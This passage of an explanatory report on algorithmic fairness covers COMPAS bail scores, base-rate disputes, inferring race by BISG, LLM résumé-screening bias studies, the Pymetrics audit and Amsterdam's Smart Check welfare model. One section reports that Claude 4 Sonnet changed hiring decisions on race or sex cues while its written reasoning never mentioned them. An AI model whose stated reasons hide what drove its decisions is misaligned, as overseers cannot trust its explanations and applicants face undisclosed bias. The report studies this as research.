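| False positive rate | 33% | 11% |

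The false positive rate is three times as high in group A, although the court used the same standard for both groups and the risk estimates were correct. Economists call this the problem of infra-marginality. Whether a court discriminates depends on how it treats people near the threshold, while an error rate averages over everyone, including people far from it.

Equalising false positive rates between Black and White defendants would require a different threshold for each group. Corbett-Davies and Goel estimated the risk of violent reoffending in Broward County and assumed that 25% was the right threshold for detention. The best way to equalise the rates was then to use thresholds of 17% and 31%. They give the lower figure for Black defendants, but this appears to be a slip, because they then say that White defendants would face the stricter standard. A White defendant with a 20% risk would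 be jailed, while a Black defendant with a 30% risk would be released. Corbett-Davies and Goel argue that this could hurt both groups, since the victims of violent crime often belong to the offender's own community.

False positive rates can also improve for bad reasons. When Corbett-Davies and Goel blurred the risk estimates for Black defendants, the two groups' false positive rates became equal only once the AUC for Black defendants had fallen from 0.76 to 0.57, barely better than guessing. More arrests can also lower the rate. Suppose a court wrongly detains 45 of 100 people who would not reoffend. Police then arrest another 100 low-risk people for minor drug offences, none of whom would reoffend, and the court releases them all. The false positive rate falls from 45% to 22.5%, even though the court still wrongly detains the same 45 people.

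In a 2023 revision of the paper, Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues extend the argument to admissions at a college that values both academic preparation and diversity. Several popular fairness rules would lead the college to admit a class that was less diverse and less prepared than it could otherwise have chosen. Isley and colleagues found a similar effect in their admissions experiments, where forcing a gap to zero reduced the number of women admitted.

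These are good reasons not to treat unequal error rates as proof of discrimination, but weaker reasons to ignore those rates, because people wrongly detained in group A are harmed whatever caused the gap. A single threshold is also only as fair as the risk estimates behind it, and calibrated estimates can still be poor. Corbett-Davies and Goel describe a bank that judges applicants only by postcode. If Black and White residents of each postcode default equally often, the scores are calibrated, yet the bank can refuse creditworthy Black applicants because it ignores their incomes and credit histories.

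### Where the base rates come from

Critics of the single threshold question the base rates, and some argue that the real difference between groups is smaller than the recorded one or doesn't exist. COMPAS's accuracy was measured against arrests, but many offenders are never caught. Chouldechova cites national figures in which police cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes.

Suppose 40% of each of two groups reoffend, but police arrest 60% of the reoffenders in one group and 45% in the other. The recorded reoffending rates would be 24% and 18%. A model that predicted arrests perfectly would pass tests of error rates and calibration, yet it would flag people in the more heavily policed group a third more often. *Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews* (2018) argues that longer sentences for that group would then be hard to justify, but also that the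 true reoffending rates usually cannot be measured.

A data-processing mistake can change a base rate. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found that ProPublica had applied a cutoff date incorrectly and kept too many reoffenders in its data. Correcting this lowered the overall two-year reoffending rate from 45.1% to 36.2%. The false positive and false negative rates hardly changed, because the first is calculated only among people who did not reoffend and the second only among people who did. Positive predictive value (PPV), the share of people flagged as high risk who reoffend, includes both groups and therefore depends on the base rate. If the error rates stayed the same, the correction would cut overall PPV from 61% to about 52%.

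Other critics accept that a difference is real but attribute it to past discrimination, such as worse schools or exclusion from jobs. Corbett-Davies and Goel agree that social and economic discrimination contributed to differences in reoffending, but reply that an estimate of someone's present risk can still be accurate and that changing it may not improve anyone's life. The critics can answer that even an accurate estimate may prolong the harm if it leads to jail or a refused loan.

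Whether a difference between groups counts as discrimination seems to depend partly on what the decision does. If past poverty has made diabetes more common in one group, testing more of its members helps them, and equal testing rates would leave more of their illness undiagnosed. Using the effects of past poverty to refuse someone a loan is harder to defend, even if the prediction is correct.

Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016), in *On the (im)possibility of fairness*, trace much of the disagreement to assumptions about measurement. A college may want to know an applicant's perseverance but have only questionnaire answers. Some people assume that such measurements are close to the truth ("what you see is what you get"). Others assume that the groups have similar underlying abilities ("we're all equal"), so they attribute a difference in measurements to bias in society or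 in the measuring. Friedler and colleagues show that most fairness methods depend on one of these assumptions, usually without stating it.

This also helps with an older dispute over whether fairness means treating similar individuals alike or achieving similar results for groups. *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* (2019) argues that the two aims need not conflict. Someone who thinks one group has had to overcome more to get the same test score can treat its members as more able than their scores suggest. This is a judgement about individuals, and it also narrows the gap between groups.

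### Changing the label or the policy

A third approach changes the outcome the model predicts, or how people use its predictions, instead of adding a fairness rule to the model. In the health-cost case, researchers had the model predict illness rather than cost. For bail, a developer could predict arrests for violent crime rather than all arrests, which include drug arrests that depend heavily on where police look.

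Corbett-Davies and Goel also recommend keeping the estimate of risk separate from the choice of policy. A court need not jail someone because they have a 20% risk of violent crime. It could offer support instead, or set a higher threshold for jailing single parents because jailing them also harms their children. But a model's buyer may have no power to change such policies, and a better label may not exist.

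Equalising labels across groups does not necessarily correct them. Webster describes work by Sariola and colleagues on data from a large experiment on age discrimination in hiring. When they equalised the base rates of the age groups, models appeared unbiased by the usual measures. But when they corrected the test labels using the experiment's results, a 10-point disparity remained, and under some conditions the apparent direction of discrimination reversed.

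Developers could instead try to remove all information about group membership from the inputs. Smola and Smola prove that if base rates differ between groups, removing all of this information, both overall and among people with the same outcome, also removes everything that helps to predict the outcome. Removing only part of it can preserve some predictive power, but the trade-off gets worse as the difference in base rates grows.

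### Telling a real difference from a faulty measurement

More analysis of the same scores and labels may not settle whether a difference between groups is discrimination. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016) constructs two lending models in which group, score and repayment have the same joint distribution. One raises or lowers an applicant's score according to group membership, or a stand-in such as the language spoken at home. The other uses only wealth, which determines whether people repay and differs between groups. Any test that uses only group, score and repayment will give the same result for both models, although many people would object only to the first.

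A matched-pair test could distinguish the models, because changing the group or the language would alter only the first model's score. But it would not show whether the repayment records were accurate. Testers need evidence from outside the records to check their accuracy, as the blind skills test provided in the earlier hiring example.

For crime, researchers can compare arrests with victims' descriptions of offenders and with anonymous surveys about offending. According to Corbett-Davies and Goel, the racial make-up of people arrested for violent crimes is consistent with both. But members of minorities who commit drug crimes are substantially more likely to be arrested than White people who do.

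In Broward County, the recorded reoffending rates were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for White defendants for all offences, and 21% and 12% for violent offences. If everyone arrested had reoffended and the true rates were equal, police would have had to catch White reoffenders about 77% as often as Black reoffenders for all offences, and 57% as often for violent offences. The imbalance for violent offences is larger, and the victim reports are evidence against it. Faulty measurement is therefore a more plausible explanation for much of the gap in all arrests than for the gap in violent arrests, although policing in Broward County could still differ from the national pattern.

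Some outcomes, such as missed loan payments, need less checking because they are the events the system is meant to predict, whereas an arrest only suggests that a crime took place. Even so, a lender that charges one group higher interest may cause some of the defaults it records.

### What evidence cannot decide

Even with perfect records, people would still have to decide which mistakes matter most. If a flag sends someone to jail, a false positive harms that person, so many people would give priority to equal false positive rates. If the flag brings extra medical care, the harm falls on the sick people the model misses. Setting the threshold is also a value judgement, because a court that sets it at 25% accepts detaining four people to prevent one violent crime.

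Adding more standards does not avoid the choice. Smola and Smola prove that whenever two groups' data differ, a model can satisfy every criterion on a finite list and still violate another, even if the base rates are equal. Under their theorem, any difference in the data is a possible violation, including differences that nobody would consider unfair, so the theorem does not show that every model discriminates. But a developer cannot certify a model as fair just because it passes a list of tests, however long.

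*When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) warns that reporting only one measure can hide the trade-off between measures, and it reports gaps in both selection rates and error rates for every system it evaluates. Developers can at least do the same, and they should also state which gap they prioritized and why.

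## What can be checked when the training data or people's group membership is hidden?

Comparing selection or error rates across groups requires knowing who belongs to each group, and checking whether training data is representative requires access to the data. Many organisations lack that knowledge or access. A lender may have no record of its customers' race, and a company that builds a hiring tool on a ready-made language model usually cannot see the text the model was trained on.

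### Asking people for their group

*Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination* (Kallus, Mao and Zhou, 2019) explains why group data is often missing. US lenders are allowed to ask mortgage applicants about race and ethnicity, but not applicants for credit cards, car loans or student loans. Health insurers and hospitals lack this information for most patients, partly because it is expensive to collect and partly because people fear discrimination if they answer.

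An organisation that is allowed to ask people about their group membership can make answering voluntary, but missing answers can distort the result. Suppose an employer accepts 400 of 1,000 applicants in group A and 300 of 1,000 in group B, and asks about group membership after announcing its decisions. In group A, 80% of both accepted and rejected applicants answer. In group B, 80% of accepted applicants answer (240 people), but only half of rejected applicants do (350 people). Among those who answered, the selection rate is 40% in group A and 240 / 590 = 41% in group B, so the real gap of ten percentage points does not appear.

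Asking on the application form avoids this problem, because applicants don't yet know the decision, but people who expect discrimination may still be more likely to leave the question blank. The Pymetrics figures have a similar weakness, since they cover only applicants who stated their race.

### Inferring the group from a name and address

When nobody has asked, analysts in the United States often use Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which estimates each person's race from census figures for surnames and places. With two groups, A and B, the calculation is

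P(B | surname, place) = P(B | surname) × P(place | B) / [P(B | surname) × P(place | B) + P(A | surname) × P(place | A)].

Suppose 30% of people with a certain surname are in group B, and a certain neighbourhood is home to 20 of every 100,000 people in group B and 5 of every 100,000 in group A (all invented figures). For someone with that surname who lives there, the probability of belonging to group B is

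(0.30 × 20) / (0.30 × 20 + 0.70 × 5) = 6 / 9.5 ≈ 63%.

Adding the address roughly doubles the estimate from the surname alone. The formula assumes that, within each group, people's surnames are unrelated to where they live.

According to Kallus and colleagues, the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau used BISG estimates in the analysis behind a $98 million settlement with Ally Bank over car loans to minority borrowers.

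### How inference distorts a gap

Suppose a lender serves two neighbourhoods and knows only what share of each neighbourhood belongs to group B.

| | North | South |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Of whom in group B | 100 | 700 |
| Applications approved | 800 | 600 |

If the lender treats neighbours alike regardless of group, it approves 900 of the 1,200 people in group A (75%) and 500 of the 800 in group B (62.5%), a true gap of 12.5 points. An analyst who assigns everyone to their more likely group will count all northerners as A and all southerners as B, and report a gap of 80% − 60% = 20 points. Kallus and colleagues cite two studies of mortgage data in which assigning race this way tended to overstate the true gap. Another study they cite found that the estimated gap depends heavily on the probability the analyst requires before assigning someone to a group.

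The analyst could instead count each northerner as 10% of a person in group B and each southerner as 70%. This gives the correct gap of 12.5 points here, but it would give the same gap however the lender divided each neighbourhood's approvals between the groups. If the lender had approved only half of the group B applicants in each neighbourhood, and enough people from group A to keep the totals the same, the true gap would be 33 points and the estimate would still be 12.5. The weighted method cannot detect discrimination between people with the same surname and address.

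### Bounds in place of a single figure

The lender's figures still rule out some possibilities. In a neighbourhood with n applicants, of whom n_B are in group B, the number of approvals that went to group B must lie between

max(0, n_B + approvals − n) and min(n_B, approvals).

In the South, the lender rejected only 400 people, so it must have approved at least 300 of the 700 people in group B. It approved at most 600 of them. In the North, it may have approved none, some or all of the 100 people in group B. Group B therefore received between 300 and 700 of the 1,400 approvals, and the gap could range from 54 percentage points in favour of group A to 29 in favour of group B.

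Kallus and colleagues prove that bounds of this kind are the tightest the data allow, so adding more applicants would not narrow them. An analyst can get a single figure only if names and addresses perfectly predict either the group or the decision, or by adding an assumption, such as that the lender treats neighbours alike. But the test may be meant to check that same assumption.

Better predictors of group membership limit the possible gap much more tightly. If group B made up 1% of the North and 99% of the South, and approvals stayed the same, the gap would be between 18 and 22 points in favour of group A. The analyst could then be sure of a disparity without knowing any individual's group.

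In practice the bounds can be too wide to show whether there is a gap between groups. Kallus and colleagues tested them on 14,903 US mortgage applications, using county, income or both to predict race. They could check the results because the public data include applicants' self-reported race, but they could not test BISG itself because the data lack surnames. The bounds always contained the true gap, but they were wide and always included zero. In a second test, on doses of the blood thinner warfarin, genetic data predicted race much better and the bounds were narrow.

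### Privacy against detection

Each way of obtaining the missing group data reduces privacy. Self-reports give an organisation information it could misuse. Inference creates sensitive records about people without their consent, and many of the records are wrong. In the BISG example, more than a third of the people labelled as group B would belong to group A.

Leaving group membership unrecorded protects people less than it seems to, because a model can often infer it anyway, as in the admissions study by Isley and colleagues. Without the record, the organisation could not measure a difference in how its own model treated the groups.

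Where the law permits, a good compromise is to ask a random sample of people which group they belong to, store their answers where decision-makers cannot see them, and report only totals. About 350 people per group are enough to detect a difference between selection rates of 40% and 30%, if most of them answer. Inferring group membership is more defensible for estimating totals than for labelling individuals, and an analyst who does so should report bounds with any single figure.

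### When the training data is hidden

A company that buys a general-purpose language model cannot compare the model's training data with the people who will apply for the company's jobs, so it has to test the model's outputs instead. Even a full list of the training text would be hard to use, since most of it has nothing to do with job applicants.

Matched-pair tests suit this situation because they need only the model's answers. They can show that a sign of group membership, such as a name, changes a given model's answers under a given prompt, but not whether the cause is the original training text, later training or the prompt. The result may not hold after the provider updates the model. The tests also cover only the groups someone thought to include. Most studies vary signs of race and sex, while Yashwant and colleagues also varied age, place of residence, language and signs of disability.

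Five studies from 2025 and 2026 asked language models for different kinds of hiring judgement. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) asked whether to invite a candidate to a phone screen, and *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) asked whether to offer an interview. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Castleman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) had models choose between two candidates. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) asked for salary estimates, and *Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) compared scores from 0 to 100.

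| Study | Models | Material | Differences between groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | 14, released from 2023 to April 2026 | 24,024 Black–White pairs per model | Oldest model: 2.1 points in favour of White names and 1.9 in favour of men. Others: no clear gap, or up to 3.0 points in favour of Black names and 5.8 in favour of women |
| Karvonen and Marks | GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash and several open models | 111 résumés from IT | Up to 12 points in favour of Black and female candidates |
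| Castleman and colleagues | 9, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 | Résumé pairs built from 186 job descriptions | White men generally chosen least often; GPT-5 almost even |
| Keita and colleagues | 5, mostly older | 2,484 résumés, each in 12 versions | Salary estimates 1.0% to 2.8% higher for men |
| Roy and colleagues | 4 open models, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 210 résumés, each with 80 Indian names | No significant difference between caste groups |

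Most of these gaps are small by the four-fifths standard. In the study by Gao and colleagues, the largest racial gap, from the small model Llama 3.1 8B, corresponds to an impact ratio of about 0.93. The exception is Claude 3 Haiku, which accepted only about a quarter of candidates, so its gap of 5.8 points in favour of women gives men an impact ratio of about 0.79.

### Why the studies disagree

GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, favoured White and male names, but no later model that Gao and colleagues tested significantly favoured either. They suggest that developers' efforts to train prejudice out of their models first overcorrected and then came closer to neutrality. The results fit this explanation, but the study did not test it and had only one early model for comparison. The newer models also varied. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, showed no clear gap by race or sex, while GLM-5.1, released a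 month later, favoured Black names by 1.6 points.

The preference a check finds also depends on the type of answer requested. In the phone-screen study, GPT-4o-mini answered yes for women 1.85 percentage points more often than for men. In the salary study, when the same model acted as a recruiter, its salary estimates averaged $899 higher for men. An employer could find a preference for either sex by choosing which question to ask.

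The two studies also signalled sex differently. Gao and colleagues changed only names. Keita and colleagues added pronouns and titles, and described men with words such as "decisive" and women with words such as "empathetic", because real applications and references often contain such differences. These descriptions caused much of the gap in salary estimates. When the researchers tested them separately from the names, titles and pronouns on 300 résumés, the descriptions raised men's estimates in all eight combinations of model and recruiter role. The names, titles and pronouns did so in only four, where they accounted for between a third and three-fifths of the gap.

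A study can also find no gap because the model did not detect the sign of group membership. Keita and colleagues asked four models to identify the group each application was meant to suggest. The models correctly identified the Arab, Asian, Black and Hispanic versions at least 98.5% of the time, but the Native American ones only 48% of the time and the White ones 8%. They mostly answered that they could not tell.

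Results also depend on whether researchers examine race and sex together. Keita and colleagues cite an experiment by An and colleagues in which a GPT model scored about 361,000 résumés and gave women higher scores but Black men lower ones.

### Adding a realistic job

Many tests give the model a résumé and a short instruction, without the details an employer would supply. Karvonen and Marks started with such simple prompts, which also told the models not to discriminate, and found almost no racial gap. They then added a company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With details from Meta, the gap for one open model, Mistral Small 24B, rose from about 2 points to 11 in favour of Black candidates. Three commercial models developed gaps of 6 to 9 points.

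Asking the commercial models to reason before answering removed the gap, but the gap came back when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. The stricter cut-off might have exposed an existing preference by putting more candidates near the threshold. That does not obviously explain the effect of the company description. The researchers suspected that Meta's language about diversity was responsible, but the gap was about as large after they removed it.

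A recruiter would not have found the discrimination by reading the models' explanations. Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when the signs of race or sex changed, but its written reasoning never mentioned either.

Removing names from résumés may not hide race from a model. Karvonen and Marks took anonymous résumés and added membership of an alumni network from either a historically Black college, such as Howard, or a mostly White one, such as Georgetown. The models favoured the graduates of Black colleges. This preference could have been about the colleges rather than race, so the researchers examined the open models' internal numbers. Using names in unrelated examples, they found the direction in which these numbers differed, on average, between Black and White candidates. They then moved every candidate to the midpoint along that direction. This removed most of the college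 gap, which suggests that the models were inferring race from the colleges.

The same edit reduced the gaps in the other tests to less than 2.5 points. The edit requires access to the model's internal numbers, which a company using the model through a provider's service does not have. The company can still test the model with its own prompt, job advertisements and cut-off, and repeat the test whenever any of them changes.

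Roy and colleagues tested some of the newest models in these studies by having them score candidates for roles in India. They compared surnames from groups that the Indian constitution protects because of caste or tribe with other surnames, and found no overall difference in scores. Individual scores still varied a great deal. For a surgeon's job, DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave "Rahul Damor" 30 and "Rahul Tiwari" 70 for the same qualifications, while another model gave a surname from a protected group 78 and one from an unprotected group 55. The researchers picked out these cases afterwards, so the cases are weak evidence about caste, but they suggest that a candidate's score can depend heavily on an irrelevant detail even when the group averages match.

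### How an incompetent model can look fair

Suppose a model ignores the applications and accepts half of the applicants at random. Two groups each have 200 applicants, of whom 80 are suitable. In each group, the model will accept about 40 of the 80 suitable applicants and 60 of the 120 unsuitable ones. The selection rate, true positive rate and false positive rate will all be about 50% in both groups, so the model will pass a check that compares these rates between groups even though it is useless for hiring.

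In 2025, Webster looked for this problem by testing bias and competence together in the free versions of eight AI services, including ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok. Some services offered a faster and a slower model, so he tested 13 models in all. For the bias test, he wrote three résumés, each for a different job, and made 18 versions of each, using different names that suggested Black, Hispanic or White men and women. He submitted every version three times and compared the scores with those for the same résumé without a name.

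The results had no consistent direction. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave the weakest résumé a much lower score whenever it had a name. The drop was 8 points for White women and 17 to 24 points for everyone else. Grok 3 seemed far more neutral. Its average scores for the two stronger résumés did not change when names were added, whichever group's names were used.

For the competence test, Webster also submitted each nameless résumé for the other two jobs. ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, gave the human resources résumé 83 out of 100 for the human resources job, and gave the other two 61 and 24. Grok 3 gave the matching résumé 92 and the other two 92 and 89. Whether a résumé matched the job explained 79% of the variation in ChatGPT's scores and none of the variation in Grok's.

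A further test suggested that Grok 3 did distinguish between candidates, but largely by their vocabulary, which stays the same when only the name is changed. Webster wrote two résumés for a finance director's job, both describing applicants who had worked only in the service industry. One used many financial terms absurdly, such as in a claim to have overheard conversations about working capital. Grok 3 gave that résumé 92 and the ordinary one 15. ChatGPT gave both low scores.

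These models are now more than a year old, and three résumés are a narrow test. Castleman and colleagues ran a broader one with pairs of candidates in which one had everything the other had plus one to three relevant qualifications. With three extra qualifications, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 picked the better candidate at least 98% of the time. With only one, GPT-5 did so 83% to 90% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4 did so 87% to 93% of the time, depending on which model had written the résumés. Llama 3.3 70B did so only 44% to 50% of the time. Most models' mistakes were refusals to choose between the two, which are less harmful if a person then reviews the pair.

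Newer models can still fail simple tests of competence. When Roy and colleagues removed three required qualifications from a software engineer's résumé, the average score MiniMax-M3 gave it fell from 72 to 59.5. But when asked for a yes or no, the model shortlisted both versions every time, so an employer who used only those answers could not have seen that the scores differed. Order also affected the results when DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Nemotron-3-Ultra compared two résumés. They chose the stronger one less than half the time when it came first.

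A model can judge qualifications accurately and still favor some groups. Of the nine models that Castleman and colleagues tested, Claude Sonnet 4 was the best at identifying the stronger candidate, but when candidates were equally qualified, it selected some groups more often than others. GPT-5 was nearly as accurate and showed almost no such difference, so a buyer who compared the two on accuracy alone would have chosen the less even-handed model.

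## Do systems that pass the checks behave as expected in use?

Developers test a model before deployment to predict how it will treat new people. They rarely publish results from actual use, so outsiders can check few of these predictions. Two exceptions are Pymetrics, whose games employers used to screen job applicants, and Smart Check, a program that Amsterdam built to screen welfare applications. Both developers put unusual effort into fairness, and outsiders later obtained results for real applicants.

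### How Pymetrics tested its models

Pymetrics usually built a model for a particular client and job. Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, in *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (2021), describe the process:

1. Between 50 and 100 of the client's best performers in the job play the games.
2. Pymetrics trains a model to tell their results from those of other players in its database, whom it picks to resemble likely applicants.
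3. It runs the model on a "bias group", typically more than 10,000 past players who volunteered their race and sex. Each group makes up an equal share.
4. If any group's impact ratio is below 0.8, a data scientist looks for a fairer set of game features. If no model passes, Pymetrics releases none.

In a white paper, Pymetrics (2023) compared such checks to the safety tests of a new car.

Wilson's team carried out an outside audit in 2020. Pymetrics funded it through a grant to Northeastern University, which received the money before the auditors reported their findings. Four of the paper's eight authors worked for Pymetrics, but the auditors kept control of the methods and results.

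The auditors read the source code and confirmed that it applied the four-fifths rule as Pymetrics claimed and did not use race or sex as inputs. They also manipulated the employees' data, as a dishonest client might, but never got a biased model past the test. Some groups had skipped more games than others, so the auditors tried several ways of filling in the missing results, but the impact ratios barely changed. They concluded that Pymetrics had passed. Kun (2025) still presents the case as an example of accountability done well in *Can AI be Accountable?*

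The Pymetrics audit had a narrow scope. The auditors had agreed not to question the four-fifths rule or test combined groups such as Black women. They did not examine whether the company's games measure the ability to do a job, or how the company re-tested its models each year on real applicants.

They also could not establish whether the bias group resembled the applicants for any particular job. It consisted of people who had applied to Pymetrics' earlier clients and chosen to state their race. Pymetrics showed that its players came from 191 countries and that its models covered 16 of 23 major occupational groups, which is some reassurance, but a varied pool can still differ from the applicants for a particular job.

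### What happened to real applicants

Bommasani and colleagues obtained Pymetrics' recommendations on 4,197,168 applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, from December 2018 to December 2022. Pymetrics could not edit or veto their research. Across all positions, its models recommended 52.5% of Black applicants, 53.3% of Asian applicants, 56.8% of Hispanic applicants and 58.3% of White applicants. The impact ratio for Black applicants was 52.5 / 58.3 = 0.90, well above the passing threshold.

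The results looked much worse when the researchers examined each position separately, as US guidelines did.

| | Black applicants | Asian applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Positions with adverse impact on the group | 10.6% | 5.3% |
| Share of the group's applications that went to those positions | 25.9% | 14.7% |
| Extra recommendations if the group had matched the most selected group there | 11,513 | 29,320 |

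Only 0.5% of positions showed adverse impact on White applicants.

### How pooling hides adverse impact

Pooling positions can dilute a large gap in selection rates. Black applicants submitted 39,986 applications to the positions with adverse impact against them, and a shortfall of 11,513 recommendations there is a gap of 29 percentage points. Spread over all of the roughly 155,000 applications from Black applicants, the same shortfall is only about 7 points. With a White selection rate of 58.3%, a gap has to exceed 11.7 points to break the four-fifths rule, so a 7-point gap would pass.

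Gaps in opposite directions can also cancel out. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* describes a hypothetical tool that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs but rarely for finance jobs. Large gaps in favour of Black applicants seem to have been uncommon at Pymetrics, since few positions showed adverse impact on White applicants. Dilution therefore probably explains more of the result than cancellation does.

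Pooling can even reverse a gap if groups apply for different jobs. In this invented example, both jobs favour White applicants:

| | White applicants recommended | Black applicants recommended | Impact ratio for the less selected group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse job | 80 of 100 (80%) | 540 of 900 (60%) | 0.75 |
| Finance job | 360 of 900 (40%) | 30 of 100 (30%) | 0.75 |
| Both jobs | 440 of 1,000 (44%) | 570 of 1,000 (57%) | 0.77 |

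The pooled figures suggest adverse impact on White applicants, because most Black applicants applied for the job that was easier to get.

When Bommasani's team combined positions within each occupational group, the impact ratio fell below 0.8 only in architecture and engineering, where it was 0.65 for Black applicants and 0.79 for Asian applicants.

### Why models that passed could still fail

The study does not establish why the models had adverse impact. The researchers could not see how Pymetrics had developed the models, and some of the positions date from before the audit. Most of the findings are probably not due to chance, because the correction for multiple tests should limit false alarms to about 5% of the positions identified.

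The auditors' worry about the bias group is a plausible explanation. Suppose a model recommends 60% of people who have worked in finance and 40% of people who have not. If a quarter of each racial group in the bias group has worked in finance, the model recommends 45% of both and passes. If a bank then uses the same model for a job where 80% of White applicants and 20% of Black applicants have worked in finance, it recommends 56% of White applicants and 44% of Black applicants, an impact ratio of 0.79.

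Missing data adds uncertainty. About 60% of applicants did not state their race, perhaps partly because employers decided whether Pymetrics could ask. Bommasani and colleagues expect that they undercounted adverse impact, since they had to leave out positions where too few applicants had stated their race. But voluntary answers can distort the selection rates in either direction.

The study also doesn't show that the models rejected better candidates, because it has no measure of how well anyone would have done the job. It has no record of how the same employers would have screened these applicants without Pymetrics, so it doesn't support the researchers' claim, in their article for Stanford HAI, that such tools increase racial bias.

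Pymetrics could have checked for the problem before each launch by scoring the first applicants for the job without showing the employer the results, but one position might not have provided enough data. The average position received 2,404 applications. At the overall rates, about 86 would have come from people who said they were Black and 341 from people who said they were White. With those numbers, a gap just large enough to break the four-fifths rule would have been statistically significant only about half the time. A tester with several small positions can measure the gap within each one and average the gaps. In the table above, this gives an average gap of 15 points in favour of White applicants, whereas pooling the positions gave a gap in the opposite direction.

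### Rejection by many employers at once

Some effects appear only when many employers use the same supplier. Pymetrics stored each applicant's game results and reused them for up to 330 days, and 42 of its models served more than one company. An applicant whose results suited few models could therefore be rejected repeatedly.

Of the people who applied to four positions, Pymetrics' models rejected 10% from all four. The average rejection rate was 41.8%, so if the four decisions were unrelated, about 3% (0.418⁴) would be rejected from all four. These applicants may have chosen stricter positions than average, but Bommasani and colleagues also calculated a baseline from each position's own rejection rate, and the observed rate was significantly higher for every number of applications. In Kline's experiment with invented applications to 108 companies, by contrast, rejections by different employers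 looked unrelated.

The researchers then asked Pymetrics to run 939 applicants through 495 models. Every applicant was recommended by at least 52 of them. But if people applied to a realistic range of jobs, they would need 25 applications to bring the risk of being rejected for every job below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the models' decisions were unrelated. An employer could not discover this by testing only its own model.

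### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam's caseworkers look for welfare applications that may contain mistakes and pass them to investigators, who can demand bank statements or visit people at home. The city wanted an algorithm called Smart Check to take over this screening, send fewer people to investigators and find problems in a higher share of cases. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* is the main outside analysis. Privacy law prevented the city from sharing individual records with the journalists, so officials ran the journalists' tests and sent back totals.

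Smart Check was an additive model, similar to the one that exposed the asthma rule. It used 15 features, none of which was an applicant's sex, nationality or ethnic background, and it flagged anyone who scored above 0.56.

The city trained the model on past investigations, each labelled by whether the application had been worth investigating. Officials admitted that this label was partly subjective. More than half of the training cases were labelled as worth investigating, but in practice caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people.

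That difference changes what a score means. Suppose the training data are half positive, the true share among applicants is 7%, and the two sets of cases are otherwise alike. The odds of a positive case are then lower in use by a factor of

(0.07 / 0.93) / (0.50 / 0.50) ≈ 0.075.

A score of 0.56 corresponds to odds of 0.56 / 0.44 = 1.27 in training. In use, the odds are 1.27 × 0.075 ≈ 0.096, a probability of about 9%. To flag only people with at least a 56% chance of needing investigation, the city would have needed a threshold of about 0.94. The 7% is the share that caseworkers flagged, which may differ from the true share, but the correction would be large for any similar figure.

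### The first model and the reweighting

The city first tried the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Staff re-examined those it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The city measured fairness by the share of all people in each group who were wrongly flagged, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

By this measure, people without Dutch nationality were 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged than Dutch nationals, and people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as people with a Western one. Caseworkers, by contrast, wrongly investigated Dutch nationals more often, so the model had not simply copied their bias.

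The city responded by reweighting the training data. It gave more weight to Western cases labelled worth investigating and to non-Western cases labelled not worth investigating, and less weight to the other two combinations. A common formula for such weights is

weight = (group's share of cases × label's share of cases) / share of cases with both.

Here is how it works on 1,000 invented cases:

| Nationality | Worth investigating | Not worth investigating |
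|---|---|---|
| Western, 600 cases | 270 cases, weight 1.18, count as 318 | 330 cases, weight 0.85, count as 282 |
| Non-Western, 400 cases | 260 cases, weight 0.82, count as 212 | 140 cases, weight 1.34, count as 188 |

Before weighting, 45% of the Western cases and 65% of the non-Western cases have a positive label. After weighting, the figure is 53% for both groups, so nationality no longer helps to predict the label. The weights do not correct any individual label. They also remove the whole difference between the groups, even if part of it is real.

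Reweighting removed most of the gap between Western and non-Western applicants but widened a gap in false positive rates between full-time parents and everyone else, which the city had not tried to correct. In *Researchworthiness*, its entry in the Dutch Algorithm Register, the city describes the pilot as still to be judged and claims that the model treats groups more equally than caseworkers do on almost every sensitive characteristic.

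### The pilot

In the summer of 2023, the city used the reweighted model on all incoming applications, and this time a flag could lead to an investigation. According to Lighthouse Reports, women were now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch nationals more likely than other applicants. The number of investigations mostly rose, and the share that found a problem hardly changed.

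In late November 2023 the city announced that it would shelve the pilot. It abandoned the whole project in autumn 2024, according to Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI*.

The city's research platform, openresearch.amsterdam, gives a more favourable account. It reports that the final evaluation found fewer false positives than under the old method and could not determine whether the model discriminated. The two accounts are hard to reconcile. Caseworkers did not screen the same applications during the pilot, so the model can only be compared with their work from an earlier period, when the applicants may have been different.

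Several explanations are possible, and more than one may be true:

- **The threshold was too low.** This would explain the extra investigations, and Lighthouse Reports considers it likely. It does not readily explain why wrong flags shifted from foreign to Dutch nationals.
- **The reweighting overcorrected.** Weights that balanced the groups in the old data may have tipped the model the other way among new applicants.
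- **The applicants had changed.** More than a year separated the end of the first trial's data from the pilot.
- **The reviewers were inconsistent.** Staff decided which flags were wrong, using a partly subjective standard. If they cleared Dutch nationals and women more readily, the model would seem to flag those groups wrongly more often. But staff also judged the first trial, which had the opposite result for nationality.
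- **The difference arose by chance.** A short pilot may include few wrong flags for some groups.

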